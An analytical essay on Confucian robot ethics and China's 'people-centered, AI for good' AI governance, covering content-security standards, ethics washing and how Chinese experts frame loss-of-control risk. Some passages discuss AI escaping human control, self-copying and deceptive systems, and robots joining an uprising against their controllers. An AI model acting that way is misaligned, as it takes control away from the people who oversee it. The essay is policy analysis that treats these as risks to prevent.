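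Wong also takes up a question from another group of researchers, who ask which tasks a system should not be used for and when it should remain silent. They call this tactful restraint. The question is useful for any AI product, and engineers who measure success by usage have little reason to ask it.

The weak point of the Confucian case is its reliance on a shared idea of the good. The critics of AI for social good whom Wong discusses worried about who decides what the good is. *Datong* does not remove that worry in China, where people also disagree but have fewer ways to say so.

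### Robots that object

Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and their colleagues at the Colorado School of Mines came to Confucian ethics through experiments. Participants read about or watched someone telling a robot to destroy a computer in a room with two computers. The robot asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the right. Afterwards, participants believed more strongly than before that destroying the computer was permissible. The robot had seemed to accept the order by asking a polite question about it.

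In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) conclude that a morally competent robot should sometimes rebuke people, even when doing so is impolite. They deny that Confucians want to please everyone. A Confucian friend has a duty to remonstrate, and they think a robot that works closely with someone has a similar one. The robot should speak before the person acts, and only if the rebuke is likely to make the person reflect. Confucius saw little point in criticizing what is already done. How harshly the robot speaks should depend on its role and on how serious the wrong is.

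A rule-based designer could get the same refusal by programming the robot never to destroy property, and a consequence-based designer could get it by having the robot estimate the damage. Zhu and colleagues think refusing is not enough, because the robot should also care what kind of person its teammate is becoming. To do that, it would need a model of what that person believes and feels. *The Confucian Matador*, a companion paper (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), divides the design problem into how a robot should reason, what it should say and how it should act.

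The experiment is good evidence that a robot can weaken a norm by accident, but Zhu and colleagues leave to future studies whether a Confucian rebuke makes anyone more virtuous. They also admit that a strong rebuke may work less well than a polite hint on someone who already reflects. They hope rebukes will work partly through shame, and Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, notes that much English-language philosophy and psychology treats shame as largely destructive, while Confucians associate it with moral growth. Still, the duty to object is a good answer to the flattering chatbots that Yang and Li warned about, since a model that praises every plan adds nothing to its user's own judgment.

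### Rules for a loyal robot

In *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (Liu 2023), JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, turns Confucian virtues into rules for robots. First, a robot must "first and foremost fulfil its assigned role". Second, it must not impose on people what they would least want when it has other options. Third, it must speak and act in a trustworthy way. A later rule requires it to help people improve morally. A 2017 version of that rule, quoted by Zhu and colleagues, also requires the robot to refuse to help with projects that would bring out people's evil qualities.

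Liu compares these with three alternatives. Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. When the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues tested a version of it, a robot that had to save two "humans" (played by other robots) from a hole took too long to act in almost half of the trials and lost both. Kant's ethics requires agents who make their own laws, which a programmed machine does not do. A utilitarian robot might do terrible things for the greater good. Liu would instead build in a few general virtues and let the robot learn from a large record of how virtuous people have behaved.

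The difference is clearest with a self-driving car that could save a school bus by hitting a tree and killing its driver. If only the number of lives counts, the car should hit the tree. On Liu's account, the car should protect its driver, because that is its role. Role loyalty can leave outsiders with little protection. A laboratory assistant AI with this kind of loyalty would be dangerous if the chemist it served wanted to poison a city, and its designer would have to rely on the lower-ranked rules to stop it from helping.

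Liu supports the first rule with a remark that the *Zuozhuan* attributes to Confucius, that keeping to one's post is better than keeping to the Way. The remark and the soup comparison both come from the account of the same hunt. The duke summoned his gamekeeper by waving a bow, but the proper signal for a gamekeeper was a leather cap, so the gamekeeper disobeyed and stayed where he was, and Confucius praised him for it. Liu does not say so, but a designer could conclude that a system's role should determine who may give it orders and in what form, and that the system should ignore all other orders, whoever sends them.

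Liu also thinks that AI should have narrow roles because of its "potential superpower", and that it would be a mistake to try to build a universal robot. This is the closest these proposals come to a limit on dangerous capability. AI companies have instead built general-purpose systems. Liu's second rule could also weaken the limit, because it allows a robot to rank grave injustice as worse than physical harm. Liu finds it conceivable that robots with suitable roles and preferences could join an uprising against abuse. Anyone worried about loss of control would want to rule that out, even if the cause were just.

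Some Confucians doubt that any machine could follow their ethics. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, explains the objection with the line that the gentleman is not a vessel, which Wen Ping also used. If AI is a tool with a set function, a Confucian AI is a contradiction in terms. Seok replies that designers could train a system through its relationships, as a friend or adviser, so that it learns its duties from them rather than from a list. This is in tension with Liu's first rule, because a robot with one narrow role is a vessel by design. The narrow role makes it easier to control but less like a gentleman.

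### A patient who refuses medicine

Suppose a home-care robot looks after Mr. Zhao, who is 81 and has heart failure. His mind is clear. One evening he refuses the pill that keeps fluid out of his lungs.

On a rights-based reading, the decision is his. The robot checks that he knows what may happen if he skips the pill and that nobody is pressuring him. Then it accepts his answer and records it. It does not tell his daughter unless he has agreed. A designer who cared only about consequences would have the robot work out whether persuading him, tricking him or leaving him alone would turn out best. That designer could not in principle rule out having the robot hide the pill in his porridge.

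On a role-based reading, the robot is Mr. Zhao's carer, and a carer should find out why someone refuses. Mr. Zhao says that the pill gets him up at night and that he fell on the way to the bathroom last week. The robot offers to ask the nurse whether he could take it in the morning. His refusal has revealed a problem with the arrangement, and they change it, which is harmonization in Li's sense. A rights-based designer would allow all this too, but might be content with a robot that did nothing beyond the note.

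If Mr. Zhao keeps refusing, the advice in the *Analects* depends on the relationship. One should advise a friend loyally and stop if the friend will not listen. A son may gently remonstrate with his parents, but if they ignore him he should remain respectful and keep serving them without complaint. So a robot in the role of friend would soon drop the subject, while one in the role of son might raise it again next week. The designer has to choose the role in advance. If the hospital defines it as making sure that patients take their pills, Liu's first rule will push the robot toward pressuring him, and only the second will restrain it.

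The hardest question is whether to tell the daughter about the refusal. In Wong's account, people become who they are through their relationships, above all in the family, so keeping it from her could wrong them both. That is right in many families, but if she is impatient to inherit his apartment, his privacy may be the only protection he has. The role-based reading ordinarily gives better care, but the rights-based reading sets a firmer limit when a relationship has gone bad. A sensible designer would probably let the role-based reading guide care within limits set by the rights-based one.

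Some Confucians would object to the whole scene. Seok cites scholars who doubt that a robot can form the kind of relationship Confucian care requires. On their view, the daughter should be at the bedside herself.

### Less panic, for several reasons

Bing Song's well-known essay *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* mentions Confucian scholars who worry about family and elder care, but it mainly tries to explain why existential risk from AI has caused much less panic in China than in the West. Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, first argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place human beings above everything else. Confucians and Daoists see heaven, earth and humanity as parts of one order, and Buddhists regard all sentient beings as equal. In these traditions, people have always lived alongside beings more capable than themselves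 in some ways, such as the immortals in Daoist stories, and an AI could be another kind of super-being.

The second reason is that all three traditions treat change as normal. The third is self-cultivation. Many Chinese philosophers think people may be the real problem and will not build moral machines until they become more moral themselves.

Song offers this as an interpretation and gives no survey data. Song also mentions that many Chinese philosophers do not expect machines to exceed human intelligence. People who believe that will be calm regardless of where they rank humanity, so it is hard to tell how much of the calm comes from the older traditions. The belief has also become harder to hold as AI systems improve. Song grants that a human-centered mindset is still prevalent in industrializing China, so the explanation fits philosophers better than engineers or officials.

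Confucians do not agree on the premise. Wong writes that human beings, as followers of the Way, "remain firmly at the centre of the universe". Even in Song's account, humans have a special task, because only they can learn from nature and act to help heaven and earth flourish. If so, human extinction would be a disaster for heaven and earth as well as for humans, and a Confucian would have more reason for alarm than Song suggests.

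The appeal to change has a similar difficulty. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, the German translator of the *Book of Changes*, who wrote that there is no situation without a way out. This is good advice for most troubles, but it does not apply to a catastrophe, which in the sense used here is a situation with no way out.

Song argues that because AI is not a natural development, people should guide it and sometimes suppress it out of respect for natural ways of life. Song does not say which systems to suppress or when.

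### Whose Confucianism?

Scholars disagree about whether any of this describes Chinese policy. Di Toro thinks official documents clearly refer to the Confucian tradition, citing terms such as "harmony" and "self-reflection" in the Ethical Norms of 2021. Di Toro also connects the phrase "toward goodness" (向善), which other official texts use, with Mencius, and thinks the documents echo the view that humans have no supreme place.

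The official texts do echo Confucian language, but this is weak evidence of Confucian influence. "Toward goodness" is an ordinary Chinese phrase that Tencent also used in a company motto, and the Party uses much the same words when it asks its members for self-discipline. The Ethical Norms also make humans ultimately responsible, and the 2023 people-centered clause dropped the reference to harmony.

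Others make narrower claims. Wong says the argument for *datong* is philosophical, and leaves to others the empirical question of whether "Tech for Good" in China actually rests on Confucian values. Gal, a technology adviser to a UN panel who wrote about Chinese AI ethics for the British foundation Nesta, found that harmony had a special place in official discussions but did not yet play a more practical role.

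Chinese specialists in AI ethics do not always draw on Confucius either. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* records a forum that the institute held in Hangzhou with the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. A law professor there started from Marx to explain how algorithms control people. A roboticist criticized the economist Joseph Schumpeter's model of innovation, and a philosopher of science used Gilles Deleuze's ideas to describe data surveillance. Only one of the Chinese speakers drew on Mencius and his rival Xunzi, and that speaker also discussed Hobbes, Rousseau and Hume.

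It is therefore safer to use "Confucian" for the scholars than for the policy. Several of them were working outside China when they wrote: Wong in the Netherlands and later Sweden, Liu in California, Zhu in Colorado and Seok at an American university. The main exception is Zeng, a Beijing scientist who traces harmony to Confucius and led the drafting of an influential Chinese text. Even in that text, the harmony principle covers how laboratories and governments should treat one another and includes no instruction for the machine.

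## The sceptical case: attention drawn to benefit and order

Sceptics care less about what the slogan could mean than about what officials do under it. They claim that "people-centered" leads officials to treat safety as the delivery of services, growth and access to technology, and that "good" and "harmony" lead them to treat it as political order. Either claim could be true without the other. A government that put an AI doctor in every village and let chatbots criticize the Party would fit only the first, while one that held AI back to keep chatbots obedient would fit only the second. In both cases, the sceptics expect officials to neglect the dangers that could kill millions of people or end human control.

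### Subsistence first

The first claim rests on a ranking of rights that China adopted long before it had an AI policy. In 1991, two years after the army killed protesters in Beijing, the Chinese government published its first white paper on human rights. It put the right to subsistence before all others, since starving people can make little use of the rest. Later white papers added the right to development and called the two the primary, basic human rights. The current version is the "people-centered" doctrine, and in 2018 Xi wrote that a happy life for the people is the greatest human right. Ranking rights fits poorly with the Vienna Declaration of 1993, in which UN members, including China, agreed that human rights are indivisible.

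Under this doctrine, officials show that they respect rights mainly by counting what the state has delivered, such as the number of people who have escaped poverty. Such a count leaves out disasters that were avoided, such as a pandemic that someone could have started but didn't.

AI policy has a similar bias. In its 2025 "AI+" plan, the State Council set adoption targets for new intelligent devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but it set no comparable target for safety. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Both work at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, and they are not hostile critics, since they take Chinese work on AI safety seriously.

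Chinese diplomats use the same emphasis abroad. Audrye Wong's *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* describes how China has gained ground in developing countries with talk of "development-centric" AI and "inclusiveness". Among the initiatives Wong lists is the 2024 AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Its Chinese title uses 普惠 ("benefits for everyone") rather than 向善 ("toward good"), so "for good" in the English title refers to access.

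None of this requires bad faith. *China AI Policy*, an index by zh-ai-community, lists opinions that the State Council's General Office issued in October 2026 on keeping development employment-friendly as AI spreads. Far more people will lose a job to AI this year than will be exposed to an engineered virus, so an official who takes "people-centered" literally has good reason to start with jobs. The sceptics' strongest point is that harms people can already see will usually take priority over a disaster that has never happened.

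But the doctrine could also support the opposite conclusion. The Chinese word for subsistence, 生存, also means survival and appears in the Chinese term for existential risk, 生存风险. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses that term for the danger that machines might develop values hostile to humans. A government that ranks 生存 above everything else could therefore put preventing human extinction first without changing its doctrine. It would only have to interpret the word as staying alive, whereas the white papers mostly measure it by food, income and housing.

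### From "harmonious society" to "harmonized"

In September 2004 the Party's Central Committee adopted the goal of a "socialist harmonious society" (社会主义和谐社会). Farmers were protesting land seizures by officials, and workers were protesting unpaid factory wages. The Ministry of Public Security counted about 74,000 "mass incidents" that year. Hu Jintao described the harmonious society as democratic, lawful, fair, honest, lively, orderly and at peace with nature. The government addressed some of the grievances, and in 2006 it abolished the centuries-old tax on farming. It also expanded "stability maintenance" (维稳), under which local officials could lose a promotion if protests got out of hand.

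Internet users soon took up the word. When a post disappeared, they said it had been "harmonized" (被和谐). Censors began to filter that complaint too, so users wrote "river crab" (河蟹), which sounds almost the same in Mandarin. After Shanghai decided to demolish his new studio in the city, the artist Ai Weiwei invited supporters to a feast of river crabs there in November 2010. Police confined Ai to his house in Beijing, and hundreds of guests ate the crabs without him.

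The joke reverses Yan Ying's comparison of harmony to soup, because a censor who "harmonizes" a post removes the kind of objection that a good minister would add. Still, the history of "harmonious society" is weak evidence about AI, since the people-centered clause of 2023 no longer mentions harmony.

The word "good" gives the sceptics better evidence. China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to uphold mainstream values, spread "positive energy" (正能量, the Party's term for uplifting content) and use algorithms in a way that is "upward and toward good" (向上向善). The Interim Measures of 2023, the main regulation on generative AI, use the same four characters to describe the content that the state wants AI systems to produce. The rules therefore define "good" almost entirely by what a system should say, rather than by what it should be unable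 to do.

### What the safety standard tests

Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* calls the Interim Measures "relatively abstract". Their main political requirement is that AI uphold the core socialist values, a list of twelve words that the Party adopted in 2012, with harmony fourth. The Diplomat (2025) points out that such lofty concepts are hard to train a model on, and that regulators used technical standards to provide the missing guidance. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, standards matter even more because China took a general AI law off its legislative agenda in 2025 and now defines risk largely through standards.

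The most important standard for chatbots is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, drafted it with help from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is meant primarily for services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). CSET usually translates *anquan* as "safety", though the drafters' own English title uses "security".

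An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The developer has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them, plus a library of at least 10,000 keywords. The minimum numbers vary by group:

| Group, in the standard's order | Risks | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk | In the refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 200 | Yes |
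| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | No minimum | Not required |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | No minimum | Not required |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | No minimum | Not required |

The first risk on the list is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The second is danger to national security and interests and harm to the national image, and the third is separatism or damage to national unity and social stability. Terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, and false information follow, and the group ends with anything else the law prohibits.

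Testing starts with the training data. A developer may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must pass.

For the finished model, testers draw questions from the bank and have people grade the answers to at least 1,000 of them and software grade at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A separate test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set covers China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so the model has to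 give acceptable answers about politics and a developer can't pass by making it silent.

The order of the list is weak evidence of priorities, because any list must put something first. The numbers of questions and keywords required are better evidence. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is in the fourth group, so it needs only 20 questions and no keywords, and the refusal test doesn't cover it. The item that includes harm to the national image needs 50 questions and 200 keywords. This difference is odd for a people-centered policy, and it is the sceptics' best single piece of evidence.

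On the other hand, only three of the 31 risks are directly about threats to the political order, though officials could stretch two others, on false information and on prohibited content in general, to cover such threats. The discrimination group contains more risks than the political group, and each risk in both groups requires the same number of questions. An EU regulator would recognize most of the rest, such as defamation, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. There is no explicit mention of biological or chemical weapons or loss of control in the list. A recipe for nerve gas would presumably count as prohibited content or a danger to health, but nobody has to write a question about it.

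In July 2026 the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group published a study of political requirements in these standards. Asian researchers and human rights defenders founded the London-based Lab in 2023, according to International Coalition of Sites of Conscience's *Resilience Innovation Lab (RIL)*. The study found that the standards increasingly include such requirements, and that content departing from Party-approved narratives counts as a security risk, so companies restrict or remove it before publication. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) reports these conclusions but not the study's method or counts.

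The national standard supports the point about security risks, but the word "increasingly" needs qualification. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces the technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, before the national standard. Both texts list 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy information, so the list did not grow. But the political requirements have spread to more standards, as TC260 has since added companion standards on data labeling and training data. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft on training data, "safety" covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Party rule.

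HRIC also tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. When asked to evaluate Xi or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, it suggested changing the subject, but it evaluated Donald Trump directly and in detail. This doesn't show that the standard caused the difference. Meta's Oversight Board asked ten leading models, not all of them Chinese, to write political criticism. When the request concerned a restrictive country, the models turned it down 34 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for more permissive countries. HRIC suggests that limits in the information models are trained on also affect their answers. Some of the caution would therefore probably remain if TC260 withdrew the standard.

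Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) takes a similar view of the standards as a whole but doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow them closely. If so, the standards are better evidence of what officials want than of what developers do.

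### Chinese scholars on ethics washing

Chinese scholars make a similar complaint about 伦理漂洗, a translation of "ethics washing", a term modeled on "greenwashing" for using ethical language to look responsible without changing anything. In January 2025 Yang Jin and Du Yanyong published a paper on it in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, in a special section on AI ethics that Du had organized. According to the editor's note, printed with Xia's essay, they find ethics washing hypocritical in its motive and false in its result. They trace it to internal motives and outside pressures, and propose ways to govern it.

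The two faults can occur separately. A company that publishes an ethics code to put off a new law has a hypocritical motive, even if the code does some good. If a ministry sincerely believes in AI for good but its principle never changes a product, only the result is false. Outsiders can rarely prove a motive, but they can check a result by asking which system a developer changed, delayed or withdrew because of the principle. Wen Ping's worry that "technology for good" could remain a slogan, and Yang and colleagues' phrase "compliance on paper", are also about results.

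The European Union has faced the same charge. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write its 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, called them ethics washing after the expert group dropped the "red lines" he had wanted.

The charge of ethics washing also differs from the sceptics' second claim and conflicts with it. If the slogan were only washing, it would have no effect, yet the rules on content clearly have one, with sample sizes, pass marks and weekly keyword updates. A sceptic can make both charges only by applying them to different things, arguing that the slogan is empty about catastrophe but has real effects on speech. Some Chinese ethicists do still consider catastrophe. Much of Xia's essay, which opens the same special section, is about how humanity could survive alongside machines with goals of their own.

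### Mixed aims and reusable tests

Defenders reply that every government mixes aims when it talks about AI safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met tests of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The European Union's AI Act regulates both the most powerful models and emotion recognition in offices. War on the Rocks notes that China shares some aims with the United States, such as stopping would-be bioterrorists and cybercriminals, but has others that are squarely political.

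This reply succeeds against anyone who treats a mixture as proof of neglect, but the mixtures differ in what they require of companies. The American order affects what the government buys, so a company that ignores it can still sell to everyone else. In China, a company must file with the regulator, and include a safety assessment, before it offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion. A developer with one month left before launch will spend it on whatever could block the filing.

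Defenders can also argue that the filing system is useful whatever its original purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2023) made this point about China's algorithm registry, which regulators created for one set of rules and could reuse for the next. Companies now have staff who write test questions and update them every month, and officials know how to read the results. TC260 could add biological weapons as a 32nd risk, with 50 questions and 200 keywords. Developers could also use their data filters to remove the most dangerous passages on pathogens before training, which would be a real gain.

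The pass marks would have to change, though. Suppose the new risk had the minimum 50 questions in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave working instructions in reply to all 25 but answered everything else perfectly would score 97.5 percent and pass. The refusal test would probably not catch it either. If the risk had 20 questions in a bank of 500, about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and a model that failed only those 12 would still refuse 96 percent. An average is a reasonable way to measure rude or biased answers, where a few more or less matter little, but even one set of working instructions for a weapon that could kill millions may be unacceptable.

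Loss of control is harder still to fit into the standard, which tests what a model tells a user. Testers who worry about control need to know what a system does over many steps when it has tools and no sign that anyone is watching. They would also want to test models that a company uses only internally, but the standard defines generative AI services as services to the public.

Regulators have begun to move in this direction. In July 2026 standards bodies, which had recently approved a project for a mandatory standard, published draft safety requirements for how AI agents interact with one another and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) describes this as an extension beyond content moderation to systems that can act autonomously. A major standards body also published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats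 from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. This is good evidence that officials can extend a regulatory system they built for content.

Other additions are more ordinary. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark meant to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In November 2026, Xinhua announced a proposed China-led international standard on generative AI and named deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data as the risks that prompted it. These concerns have little to do with political order or catastrophe. They fit the first claim better than the second, since people need reliable products before they can benefit from them.

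### Redirection or breadth?

The sceptics need to show that the slogan leads officials to give catastrophe less attention than they otherwise would. Showing that it is broad isn't enough, because a slogan that is merely broad would leave their attention to catastrophe roughly unchanged. A long list of forbidden content can't prove that the slogan has this effect, because the Party controlled speech long before it had a slogan about AI.

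An experiment could test whether the slogan itself draws attention away from catastrophic risk. Researchers might give several hundred Chinese engineers and officials the same description of a new model and ask each to choose five tests to run before release. Half would first read a paragraph about people-centered AI for good, and the other half would read a neutral paragraph of the same length. If the first group chose fewer tests for weapons or resistance to shutdown, and more for national image or rural access, the sceptics would be right about the slogan itself.

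Decisions about real models would be even more persuasive. One public case of a regulator holding back a Chinese model because it could help someone make a pathogen, even though it had passed every content test, would count heavily against the sceptics. It would count just as heavily in their favor if a regulator knew of such an ability and approved the model because its politics were correct.

The drafting history contains one suggestive case. TC260's 2024 technical document listed the 31 risks and also told companies to watch for long-term risks, to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to possible uses in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The national standard that followed in 2025 kept the 31 risks, but its requirements have no such passage.

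If the drafters cut the passage because it seemed out of place in a standard about public opinion, they did what the sceptics describe. They may instead have left such dangers to another document, most likely the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024. The passage included no test or threshold, so removing it took away little protection. But a developer who works only from the current standard will no longer find a warning about weapons or self-copying AI.

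## The case that the slogan leaves room for risks that experts add

A warning about weapons or self-copying AI can return to a Chinese standard if the standard's drafters are convinced that it belongs there. On a fourth view, the slogan is mainly useful for helping specialists convince them. "People-centered" and "AI for good" neither require nor rule out testing whether a model helps with making pathogens. But a biologist who wants the test can argue that a people-centered policy has to keep people alive, and officials would find it hard to dismiss that argument as foreign or disloyal.

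The official account derives the duty to prevent catastrophe from the slogan itself. On a second view, the duty comes from experts, and the slogan only permits them to speak. If this second view is right, officials should recognize more dangers as specialists raise them, even though the slogan's two phrases stay the same, and who raises a danger should matter a great deal.

### How a foreign idea becomes a local one

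Political scientists call a shared standard of behavior a norm. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Acharya gave the leading role in spreading norms to local people, who adapt a foreign norm to fit what their society already believes, a process called norm localization. Many political scientists had previously pictured foreign campaigners teaching good global norms that would defeat bad local ones. In localization, local people graft the new norm onto an accepted local one that requires similar behavior, and they prune whatever conflicts with the local order. For example, early rulers in Southeast Asia borrowed the Hindu idea of a universal sovereign because it raised their standing, but they kept the older belief that a ruler's power came from an innate spiritual energy.

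The work needs "insider proponents", people whom their audience trusts to uphold local values. Acharya gives the example of Soviet experts who favored non-provocative defense, which means arming a country in ways that don't threaten its neighbors. They revived a "defensive" tradition in Soviet history so that critics wouldn't accuse them of copying the West.

Localization can also fail. In the early 1990s the governments of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, adapted a European idea about common security and built a new regional security institution on it. Later in the decade some proposed that members help deal with one another's internal problems. This went against ASEAN's rule of non-interference and produced little except some weak policy tools. For AI, this contrast suggests that China will accept warnings about dangerous machines more readily than foreign inspection of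 its laboratories.

### The insiders

Three people at Tsinghua University in Beijing closely fit the description of insider proponents. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. Xue Lan advises the State Council and chaired the committee that published the Ethical Norms of 2021.

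They also know the foreign debate firsthand. Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings about existential risk. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, which would eliminate them if they did nothing. Xue warned of an irreversible loss of human control in a co-written article in *Science*. Fu runs a center that has long held talks on AI and security with American think tanks.

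*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes what this group did next. In November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park that China attended, the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes. Several Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. In February 2025, alongside a summit in Paris, they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions with Tsinghua at its center. Fu presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes.

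CnAISDA does much less than Britain's institute, which tests advanced models and started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. When Singer and colleagues wrote, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, budget or testing role of its own, although some of its members test models separately. Its website was only in English. Canada, France and India had also chosen networks over new agencies, so the loose structure is not unique to China. CnAISDA's founders kept more of the original idea than some others did by putting catastrophic risk near the center of their plans, whereas France and India announced their institutes in January 2025 without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

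### From "loss of control" to "controllable"

To address loss of control, foreign researchers have proposed government testing, danger thresholds that companies set in advance and, in some cases, a pause in training. China already had a suitable norm, because officials had long demanded that technology be "controllable" (可控), and the Governance Principles of 2019 applied that demand to AI. The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 ("control is lost"), shares a character with 可控 ("control is possible"). Officials who have asked for controllable AI for years have already agreed, at least in words, that nobody should lose control of it.

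CnAISDA's founders made this graft in six proposals that they shared in Paris. The third starts with the risks and red lines on which scientists should agree, goes on to systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and ends by asking countries to keep AI safe, controllable and reliable. Anyone who accepts the familiar requirement at the end therefore has a reason to take the new danger seriously. Singer and colleagues print the text in both languages, and the versions differ:

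| Point | English version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Safety and Development Association | Development and Safety Research Network |
| What countries want to cooperate on | AI safety and governance | AI development and safety governance |
| Catastrophic or existential risks | Set early warning thresholds | Give early warning (预警) |
| What should be safe, controllable and reliable | AI technologies | Applications of AI technology |

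The difference over thresholds matters most. A threshold is a limit that someone sets before a model reaches it. Without one, a warning depends on somebody becoming worried in time. The difference may just be loose translation. Both versions also make the strong request that the world be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.

The founders thus kept the warning about the danger but cut most of the remedies. They left out the pause, the government tester and, in the Chinese version, the threshold. They also did not explain how a system might escape control. Acharya holds that pruning should leave the core of a norm intact. A pause is probably not part of the core here, because many people who fear loss of control oppose one. Testing against a limit set in advance is much closer to the core, because people could not learn from a mistake that permanently ended human control.

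The six proposals rely on the word "controllable" and use neither half of the slogan. That word is so broad that an official could claim to have met the demand by replacing foreign chips with domestic ones.

### "Even human survival"

The slogan features more prominently in a report released at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 8 November 2025. Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, led the report (China Daily, 2025). Releasing it there gave them a good way to reach the regulator, the CAC. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, the CAC runs the conference, and the report emphasizes the most advanced AI far more than the conference's earlier publications did.

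In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their contributors warn that AI may threaten international peace and "even human survival". Systems that approach superintelligence could gather resources and act across many fields at once, turning a local failure into a global one. Or a military could lose control of autonomous weapons, which might lead a rival to misjudge an attack and set off an escalation that reaches nuclear forces. They want countries to test advanced models jointly, set requirements for AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work, and agree on emergency measures that include suspending hazardous research. Their stated purpose is to make AI develop "safely, reliably, and controllably", again attaching catastrophic risks to official language.

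Here too the writers cut back an earlier proposal. In March 2023 Zeng signed an open letter that asked every laboratory to immediately stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. The 2025 report proposes a halt only after someone has identified a catastrophic or strategic risk. By the test for catastrophic-risk content, the writers name the danger, sketch how it could arise and propose a measure. But they set no threshold for what finding would be enough, don't say who would make it, and leave responsibility with international bodies that mostly don't exist yet.

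"People-Centered and AI for Good" appears in the final chapter as the basis for a global consensus. The World Internet Conference writers call this consensus "highly endogenous", by which they mean that most governments already get part of their legitimacy from protecting human dignity, welfare and safety. To put it into practice, they suggest that a UN scientific panel help sort risks into tiers, so that experts discuss the routine ones and senior leaders take up those that could affect whole systems. This would help bring a catastrophic danger to the attention of people with power. But the passages on survival come more than ten pages earlier and base their case on the danger itself, so every safety proposal would stand without the slogan.

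The slogan adds a political exchange. According to Acharya, in the last stage of localization a local norm wins recognition abroad through its link with the foreign one. Chinese officials who host a report about human extinction also get a report, co-led by a Cambridge researcher, that treats their own phrase as the world's common ground, and this gives them a reason to let the experts speak.

The experts want regular public reviews of whether countries keep their commitments, and they cite International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as a model. The theory also suggests that China will probably prune this proposal first, because its Global AI Governance Initiative lists sovereignty second among its principles.

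### MIRI's reading

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, sees statements like these as good news. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a three-page memo that quotes officials and scholars as evidence that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. It starts with Xi's call, in a July 2026 speech, for measures to prevent loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies ranks that speech among Xi's most significant public interventions on AI.

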